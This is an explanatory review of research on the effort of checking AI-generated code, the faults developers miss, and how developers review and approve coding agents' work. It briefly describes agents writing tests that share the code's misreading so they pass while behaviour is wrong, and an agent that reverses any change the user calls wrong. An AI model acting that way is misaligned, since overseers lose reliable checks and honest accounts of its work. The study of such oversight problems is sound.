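In one 2026 experiment, students showed signs of higher mental load when they read code with an AI assistant than when they read without one, while in another, students who wrote code with an assistant showed signs of lower load. Neither experiment isolated the effort of checking generated code, and professional developers' own ratings are also mixed.

### Why minutes and ratings can mislead

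Time is a poor measure of effort because ten minutes of checking can take a little concentration or a lot. One developer might confirm that a page shows the right heading, while another might trace how a change to a login system affects four files and have to remember which users may see which records. The second developer is more likely to be tired afterwards and to read the next change less carefully.

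Researchers can ask people how hard they worked, or measure something that tends to change with mental load, such as reaction time or brain activity. The two methods can give different results because a rating depends on what the person remembers and what they compare the task with. The NASA-TLX questionnaire has six scales for different kinds of strain, and many studies average them. If an assistant raises a developer's rating for mental demand by four points and lowers the one for frustration by four, the average stays the same.

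In a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, participants with AI reported less time pressure, effort and frustration than those without it, but slightly more mental demand. The groups weren't randomly assigned, and the AI group also completed more of the work, which could explain its lower frustration.

Load measured from bodily signals may be no more accurate than a rating, because most of these signals also respond to things other than mental effort, such as stress and movement. Higher load may be useful if it means the developer is concentrating on the code.

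### Slower reactions when reading with AI

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* used reaction times to measure mental load. Twenty computer science students each read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines. For three of the programs, they could ask Google's Gemini about the code on a second screen. They then answered four questions about each program without AI.

Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button worn on the thumb. Someone who is thinking hard has less attention to spare and responds more slowly. Researchers have mostly used this test to measure how much devices distract drivers. In this study, the researchers excluded periods when students were typing, because typing gets in the way of pressing the button.

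Students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had AI. They were 12.7% slower while reading and 6.9% slower while answering the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. The slowdown occurred with short, medium and long programs, and didn't depend on how much Java experience students had. Scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, but about half of the attempts got full marks, so the questions may have been too easy to show a benefit.

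Despite the paper's title, students didn't rate the work as easier with AI. Neither their NASA-TLX ratings nor their separate ratings of difficulty differed significantly between working with and without it. The researchers conclude that students failed to notice the extra effort. This is plausible, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest difference in ratings. Students also gave the ratings just after answering questions, which they had to do without AI in both conditions, so they may have been rating the questions as much as the reading.

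The experiment provides only indirect evidence about checking generated code, because the researchers wrote the programs and the students had to check Gemini's explanation of them. Some students compared the explanation with their own reading of the code, while about a quarter mostly read the explanation rather than the code. Half of the students never or rarely used language models, so people with more practice might find the same work less demanding.

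### Signs of lower load when writing with AI

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the opposite effect. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 60 students in Bari and Copenhagen worked on two Java tasks for 20 minutes each. One task was to write code that chose a phone's network connection, and the other was to write part of an online shop. Each student did one task with ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, and the other without AI, in random order. The researchers presented the tasks mainly as diagrams to keep students from pasting them into a prompt.

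The researchers compared ten measures. They recorded brain activity and gaze for students at both universities, but skin conductance and heartbeats only for the 34 in Bari.

| Measure | Usual reading | Why the reading is uncertain | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of theta to alpha brain waves | Rises as a task demands more working memory | A fall can mean easier work or less engagement | Lower on the first task only |
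| Beta brain waves | Increase with stress | Stress and mental effort can occur separately | None found |
| Blink rate | Falls when people concentrate on reading | Rises with load in physical or listening tasks | Higher on the second task only |
| Number of fixations | A high count suggests a wide search | It can also mean difficulty, though heavy load may lower the count by narrowing attention | None found |
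| Length of fixations | Long ones suggest difficult material | Careful reasoning and confusion look the same | None found |
| Skin conductance (three measures) | Rises with arousal | Surprise, such as finding a bug, also causes peaks | None found |
| Heart rate variability (two measures) | Heartbeats become more regular under effort | Movement and emotion also affect them | None found |

Both differences suggest lower mental load with AI. Burelli and colleagues think this is because students left some of the work of devising a solution to ChatGPT. But neither difference appeared on both tasks, and AI use and task order together explained only about 2% of the variation in the brain-wave ratio. Blink rate also wasn't in the researchers' preregistered plan, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

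The finding is compatible with the slower reactions in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* because the two experiments used AI differently. ChatGPT wrote code that students would otherwise have written themselves, while Gemini gave them explanations to read in addition to the code. A developer who checks generated code is spared the effort of writing it but has to understand unfamiliar code. Burelli and colleagues' averages combine checking with prompting and writing, so they don't measure how demanding the checking was.

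The signals may also mean different things when people use AI. Two of the skin conductance measures were related to students' scores when they worked without AI, but not when they used it. In the middle of the tasks, students who blinked more tended to do better without AI and worse with it. Researchers have tested such signals mostly on ordinary programming. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study that used brain activity, gaze and skin conductance to predict task difficulty with up to 84% precision. The paper found little research on developers' mental load when they use AI assistants. A method that works for ordinary programming may not work as well when a developer is checking a model's code.

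### How well students judged their own work

None of the students in the biometrics study produced a program that ran successfully with the prepared tests, and all of them used the full 20 minutes. The researchers therefore marked the unfinished solutions against a list of requirements and compared the scores with the students' NASA-TLX ratings.

Students who rated their performance highly were more likely to score above the median, and those who reported high effort were less likely to. Neither link differed significantly by whether students used AI. Burelli and colleagues conclude that developers can still judge their performance and effort accurately when they use AI.

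The study doesn't establish that students judged their own performance equally well with and without AI. Without AI, the odds of a high score were about 3.1 times as high for students who rated their performance highly as for those who didn't. With AI, the same statistical model implies a ratio of only about 1.4, though the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance. The researchers also compared effort ratings only with scores, not with the brain and gaze signals, so they can't tell whether students noticed how hard they were working.

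Students could also have ranked their own work correctly while overestimating all of it, just as developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much time AI would save.

Students' ratings of mental demand were unrelated to their scores, as was the average of all six scales. Physical demand was the only rating whose link with scores clearly changed with AI, which is surprising for desk work. Students who reported high physical demand tended to score low when they worked without AI, but not when they had it.

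### What professional developers report

Developers at the software company SAP gave different answers depending on whether researchers asked about a particular task or about AI in general. Over four days in spring 2025, the developers, who mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, recorded their everyday work and rated the mental load of each task from 1 to 7. The 21 developers covered in *Beyond Productivity* rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after adjustment for the length and general type of task.

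*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) compared only tasks that consisted mainly of development. The gap was smaller for these tasks, whose ratings averaged 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without.

These results don't show that AI caused the extra mental load, because developers chose when to use it and may have saved it for harder problems. If poor output were the main cause, developers should have rated the work as more demanding when the AI didn't help. Their ratings were only slightly higher in those cases (4.88, versus 4.70 when it did help). But developers described AI as unhelpful in only about 12 development tasks, so the study could have missed a real difference.

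The same developers answered general questions more positively. They tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort, and after their first session with Copilot in the study, they reported feeling less frustrated and stressed when programming with it. *Beyond Productivity* suggests that general answers may depend heavily on recent or memorable experiences. Both kinds of answer could also be right if AI saves effort over a week but developers use it for the hardest parts of their work.

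AI also lowered the ratings in set exercises. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), the SAP developers did short programming, debugging and writing exercises with and without Copilot, and filled in NASA-TLX after each one. Their ratings were roughly 45% lower with only Copilot's completions and 34% lower with only its chat than without Copilot, but not significantly lower when they used both. Switching between completions and chat may be tiring, but developers may also have switched because the first one they tried had failed.

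The exercises took less than six minutes on average without Copilot, and developers didn't have to fit the code into a company system. They probably had less to check than in their everyday work, which may be why the two sets of ratings differ.

The SAP developers also wore wristbands, but the data did little to help predict their load ratings once the researchers had accounted for the type of task, its length and whether the developer used AI. Of eleven measures of heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature, only variation in skin temperature clearly helped. Temperature varied less during tasks that developers rated as more demanding, but this explained only 1.4% of the variation in ratings. It may have varied less simply because people sit still when they are working on something difficult. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found a link with average temperature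 instead.

### Why checking might be tiring

Researchers have suggested several reasons why checking generated code takes mental effort, but have tested few of them directly. The best evidence is for the effect of knowing where the code came from. Participants in Tang and colleagues' eye-tracking study reported more effort when they knew Copilot had written the code, perhaps because they checked it more carefully.

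Another possible reason is that the developer doesn't know why the code was written that way. Someone who checks her own function may remember why she left out a particular case. With generated code, she has to work out the reason herself or ask the model and decide whether to believe its answer. Burelli and colleagues cite interviews in which Starr and Storey found that AI tools made work easier at first but made problems harder to solve in code that developers hadn't written, which contributed to fatigue. This supports the explanation, but testing it would require comparing people who check the same code with and without a reliable account of the author's reasoning.

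Developers also have to keep the intended behaviour in mind while they work out what the code does. Tang and colleagues' recordings show people looking back and forth between the code and its comments, but they don't measure whether this tires them. Researchers could test this by placing each requirement beside the relevant lines of code for half of the participants and comparing the two groups' mental load.

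*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* offers a related explanation, that managing the assistant adds a second task to understanding the code. But students with AI also had more text to read and a second screen to look at, and the experiment can't separate these causes. A second task also can't explain why reactions stayed slower after students lost access to Gemini. The researchers suggest that these students had understood the program less well and had to work harder to answer the questions. They didn't test this either, and the nearly identical scores don't support it.

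The last explanation is that generated code reads fluently even when it is wrong. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that an experienced reviewer can often spot a person's mistake by thinking about the problem differently, whereas a model's faulty code is likely to look right. He also points out that a programmer usually fails to change code she doesn't understand. But a reviewer can approve a change that passes the automated tests without understanding it, so she has to judge her own understanding as well as the code.

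Spinellis bases this on psychological research, including a study in which people overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers, but he doesn't test it on developers. Fluent code could also make checking feel easier, because a developer who wrongly thinks she understands it has no reason to keep reading. To test this, researchers would need to give developers fluent and awkward versions of equally faulty code, and record how hard the checking felt and how many faults they found.

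## Which faults do developers miss?

Developers seem most likely to miss faults in code that runs normally but does something slightly different from what they asked for. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found that programmers recognised only about half of the wrong assertions a model had written for short Python functions. Few experiments have counted how many faults professional developers miss in generated code, and the existing ones can't show whether the same people would do better with code written by a colleague.

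Developers don't necessarily miss the faults that models produce most often. A model may often call a function that doesn't exist, but the resulting error message is hard to overlook, while a rare mistake in rounding could go unnoticed for years.

### Which faults models produce

The broadest overview is *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* by Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), which now covers 126 studies published up to June 2026. The examples in the table come from the survey.

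| Kind of bug | Share of studies reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 83% | Wrong starting value in an algorithm, so the answer is wrong |
| Stability | 59% | No handling of a position outside the list |
| Syntax | 48% | An opening bracket that nothing closes |
| System | Under 30% | A function that calls itself forever |
| Test | 9% | A test that relies on a file that doesn't exist |

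Errors of meaning or logic were the most commonly reported type of functional bug. The percentages count studies rather than bugs, so a study that found one syntax error and 500 logic errors counts once in each row. The table therefore doesn't show how often a developer should expect either type of error. It also describes mostly older models. OpenAI's GPT family appears in 85% of the studies, and the Claude and Gemini families each appear in fewer than 10%.

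*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) counts 86,726 individual errors in code that seven models wrote in four programming languages. Each error stopped the code from compiling or made it fail while running. The count leaves out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, so it mostly covers the faults that developers are least likely to miss.

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 bugs from three early models into ten patterns, then surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers about them. According to a summary by Gao and colleagues, respondents found most patterns easy to identify, especially in an editor that checks code as they type. They had the most trouble diagnosing misread requirements, unconfirmed assumptions, and missing corner cases (unusual inputs that need special treatment).

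The models in that study are obsolete, and the survey was small. It also relied on respondents' experience, and people can only report faults they eventually noticed.

### How a fault survives a clean run

Tambon and colleagues give an example of faulty code that looks right at first glance. The model Codex had to write a function that lists the flags a command-line program accepts, such as `-h` for help. The code collected the flags correctly, but its last line sorted them alphabetically, which wasn't part of the request.

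Suppose a program defines the flags `-h`, `-i` and `-o`, in that order, and a developer tries the function on it:

1. Python accepts the code, because sorting a list is valid.
2. The function finishes without an error, because any list of flags can be sorted.
3. The output has the right form, a line of flags with spaces between them.
4. The output is also correct, because the flags were already in alphabetical order.

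Later she adds `-v` between `-i` and `-o`. The function should now return `-h -i -v -o`, but it returns `-h -i -o -v`, still without an error message. She will notice the fault only if she knows what order to expect.

Developers miss unhandled corner cases simply because they never try the inputs that trigger them. In an example from Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote a function to check whether the keys of a dictionary, a table of labelled values, are all lowercase or all uppercase. The function works when every key is text, but if one key is a number, it can crash instead of returning "False", because Python's lowercase check doesn't work on numbers.

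If a fault affects a share f of all inputs, and a developer tries k inputs at random, the chance that every one of them works is:

(1 − f)^k

A developer who tries ten random inputs has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of missing a fault that affects 2% of inputs. She would need to try about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it. One well-chosen input could also reveal the fault, but people tend to try typical inputs before corner cases.

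A misread requirement can even pass a test, if the model that sorted the flags also wrote a test that expects sorted flags.

Developers can also miss some faults that normally cause an obvious error. Models sometimes invent the name of a software package, and trying to install it usually fails. But *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites the security researcher Lanyado, who found that developers install these packages once someone has registered the invented name. An attacker could publish malicious code under such a name, and it would install without an error.

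### Reading the intention instead of the code

A person who knows what code is supposed to do may believe it does that even when it does something else. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, a study of 32 students who had completed only an introductory programming course.

In late 2024, the students each did five tasks with functions written by Code Llama, an open model then more than a year old. They first read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. Then they read the generated code and predicted what it would actually return. Half the tasks contained faulty code, and the researchers reminded the students that the code might have bugs.

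In one task, the function had to reverse the letters of each word and then sort the words. A faulty version reversed the words a second time at the end. For the words "cat" and "dog", it works like this:

| Step | Words |
|---|---|
| Start | cat, dog |
| Reverse each word | tac, god |
| Sort the list (the intended result) | god, tac |
| Reverse each word again (the actual result) | dog, cat |

The students got all three predictions right in 59% of tasks when they worked from the description, but in only 32.5% when they worked from the code. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the intended output for code that produced something different. Only three said they had assumed the code worked.

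The students did better when the code was correct, but this doesn't show that correct code is easier to understand. A student who can't follow a function can repeat the answer from its description, which earns full marks if the function is correct but is the wrong answer if the function is faulty.

The 32.5% also doesn't measure how often students noticed faults, because the experiment scored it as a failure when a student thought the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. Half of the students described such a case, and at work their suspicion would be enough to start a repair. Many of the difficulties were also typical of beginners. Eighteen students met Python features they didn't know, such as the short notation for reversing a word.

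Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers with a range of jobs and experience to judge assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program if a stated condition is false. Researchers have suggested that developers could review a few assertions about what a program must do instead of reading all of its code. This saves effort only if developers can tell when an assertion is wrong.

Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5.

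One of the functions returns the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. With the names changed for readability, the wrong assertion for it was:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second
                         and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion can reject a correct result when the first list repeats a value, though it seems to cover every part of the description. It looks for values that are in both lists, sorts them, and appears to rule out repeats by requiring a count of one. But it counts repeats in the result, not in the first list. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion expects two and stops the program. Both examples in the function's documentation would pass, because neither repeats a value in its first list.

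Kaufman and Murali also watched ten developers think aloud as they judged assertions. The developers often compared each part of an assertion with the documentation. The method is sensible, but this assertion would probably pass such a check, because each phrase in the description has a plausible counterpart in the code.

Overall, plain-English comments didn't help people judge assertions. People were less accurate when the comment described the assertion badly than when it was exact. They were also more confident with a bad comment (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99). A developer who asks a model to explain its code may therefore become more confident without being right more often.

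Despite their 49% success rate, the participants had some ability to tell the assertions apart, since they accepted 74% of the correct ones and about 51% of the wrong ones. Suppose a developer reviews 100 assertions, ten of them wrong, with the same accuracy. She accepts about 67 correct assertions and five wrong ones. Her review reduces the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7%, but she also rejects about 23 correct ones.

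These rates may not apply to ordinary code. Assertions pack a lot of logic into one line, and many programmers rarely write them. At work, a developer could also run an assertion on a list with repeated values, which would expose this fault immediately. Current models probably write fewer wrong assertions than GPT-3.5 did, but the experiment can't show whether the errors that remain are easier or harder to spot.

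Developers can recognise a correct assertion and still miss faults that it doesn't catch. For a function that finds the values two lists have in common, the correct assertion requires every returned value to appear in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list meets these conditions.

### Security flaws

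Security flaws are particularly easy to miss during normal use, because the program does what its users want until someone attacks it. For example, a function might add a student's name to a database by pasting it directly into a database command. This works for almost any name, but an attacker could enter a quotation mark followed by their own command, and the database might run it.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested 47 participants, mostly students, on five programming tasks. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them access to Codex, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. People with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

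In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found that an AI assistant did little harm to security. They asked students to program a shopping list in C, a language in which memory-handling mistakes are common and often dangerous. Some students had autocomplete from a smaller Codex model and some did not, and 58 completed code that the researchers could analyse. They concluded that students with the assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* wrongly reports this upper limit as an estimate of 10% more bugs.

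The two results may not conflict, because the tasks were so different. Most of Perry's tasks required a security decision, such as how to encrypt a message or which files a user may open. A model can suggest an unsafe choice that still works in a quick trial. The shopping list depended more on careful programming, and students had two weeks and ready-made tests, while Perry's participants had two hours for all their tasks. Perry and colleagues also found mixed effects on their one task in C.

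Neither study measured how many flaws people missed. Both examined the finished programs, which also contained flaws the participants had written themselves. Among the students with an assistant in the shopping-list study, 63% of the bugs were in code they had written and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many faulty suggestions the students had rejected or repaired. For example, students who kept 36 faulty suggestions would have a miss rate of 90% if they had received 40 such suggestions, but 9% if they had received 400.

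A flaw that developers miss can also carry over into later code. Perry and colleagues found that when participants included the assistant's earlier output in a new prompt, the assistant could repeat or worsen the security problems in it.

The rates in both studies are out of date. A 2023 replication had already found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*. Developers' overconfidence may last longer, because they still see no sign that anything is wrong when a program is insecure.

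### Experiments with professional developers

Recent experiments have given professional developers code with planted faults, but the researchers mostly didn't count how many faults the developers found.

The largest study is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* by Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026). In autumn 2025, 447 engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two or four planted bugs. The researchers tested whether labels about the code's author influence reviewers by analysing how they rated the code and its author and how many comments they left.

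Some engineers left no comments on code that contained bugs. They may have missed the bugs, or seen them and not bothered to comment in an exercise with no consequences. The researchers then required at least one comment, but a reviewer could meet that requirement by criticising a variable name. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how many bugs reviewers found.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Participants had up to ten minutes for each of four Python files, which averaged 77 lines. The researchers had planted faults that leave the code valid but make it do the wrong thing, such as a wrong variable or function call. They didn't score whether participants found the faults, and they told participants so in advance, which may have made the participants less thorough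 than usual.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closest to measuring missed faults. In the experiment, 385 developers reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. They were more likely to accept an incorrect revision when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that complex code is more demanding and leaves people less certain, so they rely more on a ready-made suggestion.

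If that is also true at work, developers miss more faults in the code they find hardest to replace or repair. But accepting a revision takes a single click, and reviewers may examine a whole program differently.

### Would they have missed the same fault in a colleague's code?

None of these experiments measured how often the same reviewers miss comparable faults in code written by people and by models. Several tested the narrower question of whether people review code differently when they believe a model wrote it.

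In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, labelling a revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect on what developers accepted. Butler and colleagues found that disclosing AI use didn't detectably change reviewers' ratings of code, though the same reviewers rated identical code lower when the label named a junior author instead of a senior one. They may have overlooked the AI disclosure, which was part of the message describing the change. Of 238 pieces of feedback on code with this disclosure, 28 mentioned AI.

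Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code but attributed some of it to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at code longer when it carried the AI label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. Their eyes jumped about the same distance between fixations with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign that participants read both equally thoroughly. The label included a prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the prompt with the code.

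Where a label changed the outcome, it made people stricter or more successful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they thought a machine had written them. In the 2024 eye-tracking study of Copilot's code, participants fixed more bugs when they knew Copilot had written it. There is no sign in these experiments that people are more lenient with code because they think a model wrote it.

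But a label can't show whether the faults themselves are harder to see. Language models and people may make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues conclude that most categories of bug in generated code also occur in human-written code, but Tambon and colleagues argue that a human developer would rarely add an unrequested step such as sorting the flags. If so, reviewers who look for the mistakes their colleagues usually make might not check for this one.

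Human code also has faults. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared Python functions written by people with versions generated by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The human code had 429,247 defects, more than ChatGPT's or DeepSeek-Coder's but fewer than Qwen-Coder's. Leaving out one group of violations cut the human total to about 227,000, close to ChatGPT's. The ranking therefore depends on what counts as a defect, and it doesn't show which defects a reviewer would notice.

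The table shows what each experiment can contribute to the comparison.

| Study | What people read or wrote | What the researchers compared | Did they count missed faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues | Model-written functions | Correct and faulty code | Indirectly, from predicted outputs |
| Kaufman and Murali | Model-written assertions | Correct and wrong assertions | Yes |
| Perry and colleagues | Their own programs | Work with and without an assistant | No, only flaws in the finished code |
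| Sandoval and colleagues | Their own programs | Work with and without an assistant | No, only flaws in the finished code |
| *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* | A change and a proposed revision | Human and AI labels, simple and complex code | Yes, as wrong revisions accepted |
| Butler and colleagues | Code mostly from earlier studies | AI-use and seniority labels | No |
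| Khojah and colleagues | Human-written code | The same code with and without an AI label | No |

A better experiment would collect real faults from code written by people and by models, and match them by type and difficulty. It would then show each fault to some reviewers who were told that a person wrote the code and to others who were told that an AI did. If reviewers missed more of the models' faults whatever they were told, those faults would be harder to see. If they missed more faults when told that an AI wrote the code, regardless of who actually wrote it, their beliefs about AI would be the cause. Matching the faults would be difficult, because the most interesting ones may be those that only people or only models produce.

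### Over-reliance and faults nobody could have found

For the same piece of faulty code, over-reliance is the difference between two shares:

over-reliance = (share who accept it when they think a model wrote it) − (share who accept it when they think a person wrote it)

Suppose 40% of reviewers accept a faulty function when it is labelled as AI-written, and 30% accept it when it is labelled as human-written. Trust in the tool accounts for the difference of 10 percentage points. The other 30 points would occur with either label, so a warning about AI would not address them.

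Some of the findings that look most like over-reliance come from studies with no comparison group who believed that a person had written the code. Zi and colleagues think their students trusted the code because a machine had written it, but the students might have trusted code from a textbook too, or relied on the description when they couldn't follow the code. Kaufman and Murali likewise had no group who believed that a person had written the assertions. Perry's study provides better evidence because it compared participants who used the assistant with people who worked without it, and those with the assistant were more confident in their code. It still doesn't show that they would have found the flaws if they had trusted the assistant less.

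Professionals say they are more suspicious of AI-written code than of code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 43.9% of respondents said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a change written by a person. Blocking more AI-written changes would let fewer faults through, but developers could also end up relying on AI too little if their doubts are often unfounded.

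Other faults are impossible to find from the code alone. Suppose a shop gives a discount to customers who buy ten or more items, and the generated code gives it to those who buy more than ten. The code is valid, and a shop could reasonably have chosen either rule. A reviewer needs to know this shop's rule to recognize the fault, which an order of exactly ten items would reveal.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows a similar pattern with AI models as the reviewers. Claude found all five planted textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every review. For five other bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, detection without written requirements ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. People may miss different bugs, but they also can't check code against a rule they have never seen.

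A developer could find the faults between these extremes, but only with more work than the code seems to deserve. It is hard to judge fairly afterwards whether the developer should have found such a fault, because it looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. A fairer test would be to give several other developers the same code, requirements and time without telling them about the fault. If most of them find it, the first developer probably checked too little. If none do, more careful reading is unlikely to help, and the team may need clearer requirements or a different kind of test.

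## How does checking change when agents write whole changes?

Developers who work with coding agents mostly check whether a change does what they asked and look through the diff, but most doubt that anyone can keep reading every line. They also have to judge things that autocomplete never produced, such as plans and proposed commands. Reviewers now receive more and larger pull requests, and people disagree about whether review limits how fast teams can work.

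### A plan, actions, a diff and tests

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let a website's users change their email address. The old address should stay in use until the user confirms the new one.

Many agents first write a plan, which might list a new form, a confirmation message and a change to the database. A plan is short and easy to correct, but it may leave out the rule about the old address, and the developer has to notice that it is missing.

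An agent writing a whole change reads files, edits them and runs commands. Some effects of these actions never appear in the finished code. For example, a command might send real emails to everyone in a test database, or a file the agent reads might contain a password. The developer may have to approve such an action during the job, before she can see what it does.

The diff shows the finished change, perhaps 400 lines in nine files. The reviewer has to work out how the files fit together and think of code that should have changed but didn't. For example, the function that sends password-reset emails may need the same change, but if the agent didn't edit it, it won't be in the diff.

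The agent may also have written tests, such as this one:

```python
def test_change_email():
    change_email(user, "new@example.com")
    assert user.email == "new@example.com"
```

This test passes if the site switches to the new address immediately, which the developer didn't want, and correct code would fail it. The code and the test contain the same misreading of her request. A passing test is evidence only if it checks for the right behaviour, so she has to check the tests too. She would find the fault by reading three lines of the test, but could easily miss it in 400 lines of code.

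### Handing over a whole task or one step at a time

How much a developer has to check at once depends on how much work she hands to the agent. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft employees use the Cursor editor's agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in early 2025. Most had never used a coding agent. They worked on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to, and dropped four for unrelated reasons. They were satisfied with the final code for 16 of the other 29 issues (55%).

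Some participants gave the agent the whole issue, and 38% of these attempts succeeded. Others divided the issue into steps and asked for one at a time. This succeeded in 83% of cases but took more prompts (11.0 per issue, compared with 7.0). Kumar and colleagues explain that developers can catch mistakes earlier when they work in small steps. When an attempt at a whole issue failed, the developer had to understand a large change and the agent's reasons for it before repairing it.

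Participants chose their own approach, and there were too few issues to rule out chance. One participant said they trusted the agent with self-contained issues but guided it through more complicated ones. If others did the same, the agent was given easier issues when it attempted them whole, and the comparison understates the benefit of small steps. The 38% figure is also out of date because current agents can finish much longer tasks.

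Participants watched the agent work after 84% of their prompts. When it changed code, they read the diff 67% of the time, its written explanation 31% of the time, and both 23% of the time. They therefore read neither after about a quarter of code changes, although they had usually watched the agent make the change. They rejected changes only 10% of the time and mostly asked for corrections instead.

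Experienced developers were also working in small steps later that year. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of 13 developers and a survey of another 99, carried out between August and October. All had at least three years of professional experience. Two of those observed had plans with more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median participant gave the agent 1.8 steps per prompt.

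Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals control agents through planning and supervision, and validate everything the agents produce. Their observations show that this validation didn't always include reading the code:

- Nine developers, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change.
- Three working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent write the code and didn't necessarily read it. They watched its decisions and checked how the program behaved, and two refused to let it install certain packages.
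- One wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing program.

The developers who knew the subject least therefore depended most on what they could see on the screen. They could find a misplaced button this way, but not a fault with no visible effect.

The survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. In their written answers, 23 called agents unsuitable for producing code that needs no changes or checking, and five called them suitable. The researchers recruited respondents from people active in AI projects on GitHub, who were probably keener on agents than most developers. The 13 observed developers may have been more careful than usual because someone was watching.

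### What developers check in the finished change

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November 2026, has the most recent figures. The researchers recruited agent users through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and the survey platform Prolific in August and September. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones. Most respondents lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code. They reported checking agents' code in these ways:

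| Check | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Comparing the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspecting diffs | 56% |
| Understanding the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Relying on automated tests | 38% |
| Relying on another developer | 21% |
| Relying on another AI tool | 12% |

In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, yet 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. At least a fifth of respondents therefore said both. They may read everything and feel they are falling behind, or they may no longer mean line-by-line review when they say "carefully".

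Fifty-five percent of respondents had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* also suggests why people can find agents both helpful and tiring. Agents reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Respondents most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%).

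An earlier experiment found a similar trade-off between getting work done and understanding it. In April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues gave 20 students difficult programming tasks, some to do with Copilot and some with the agent OpenHands. Participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. All the participants already used Copilot regularly and none had used an agent, so familiarity may explain some of the difference in understanding.

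When using Copilot, the students ran the code themselves, but they often asked the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed. This saves effort, but the explanation comes from the system that made the change. One of Kumar's participants lost confidence in the agent after noticing that it would undo a change whenever they said the change was wrong.

Chen and colleagues suspect that checking takes a larger share of the work with agents than the 22.4% measured for Copilot in 2022. They couldn't test this, because their measure of effort combined reading the agent's output with writing the next prompt.

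### Approving what the agent does

*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked people how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

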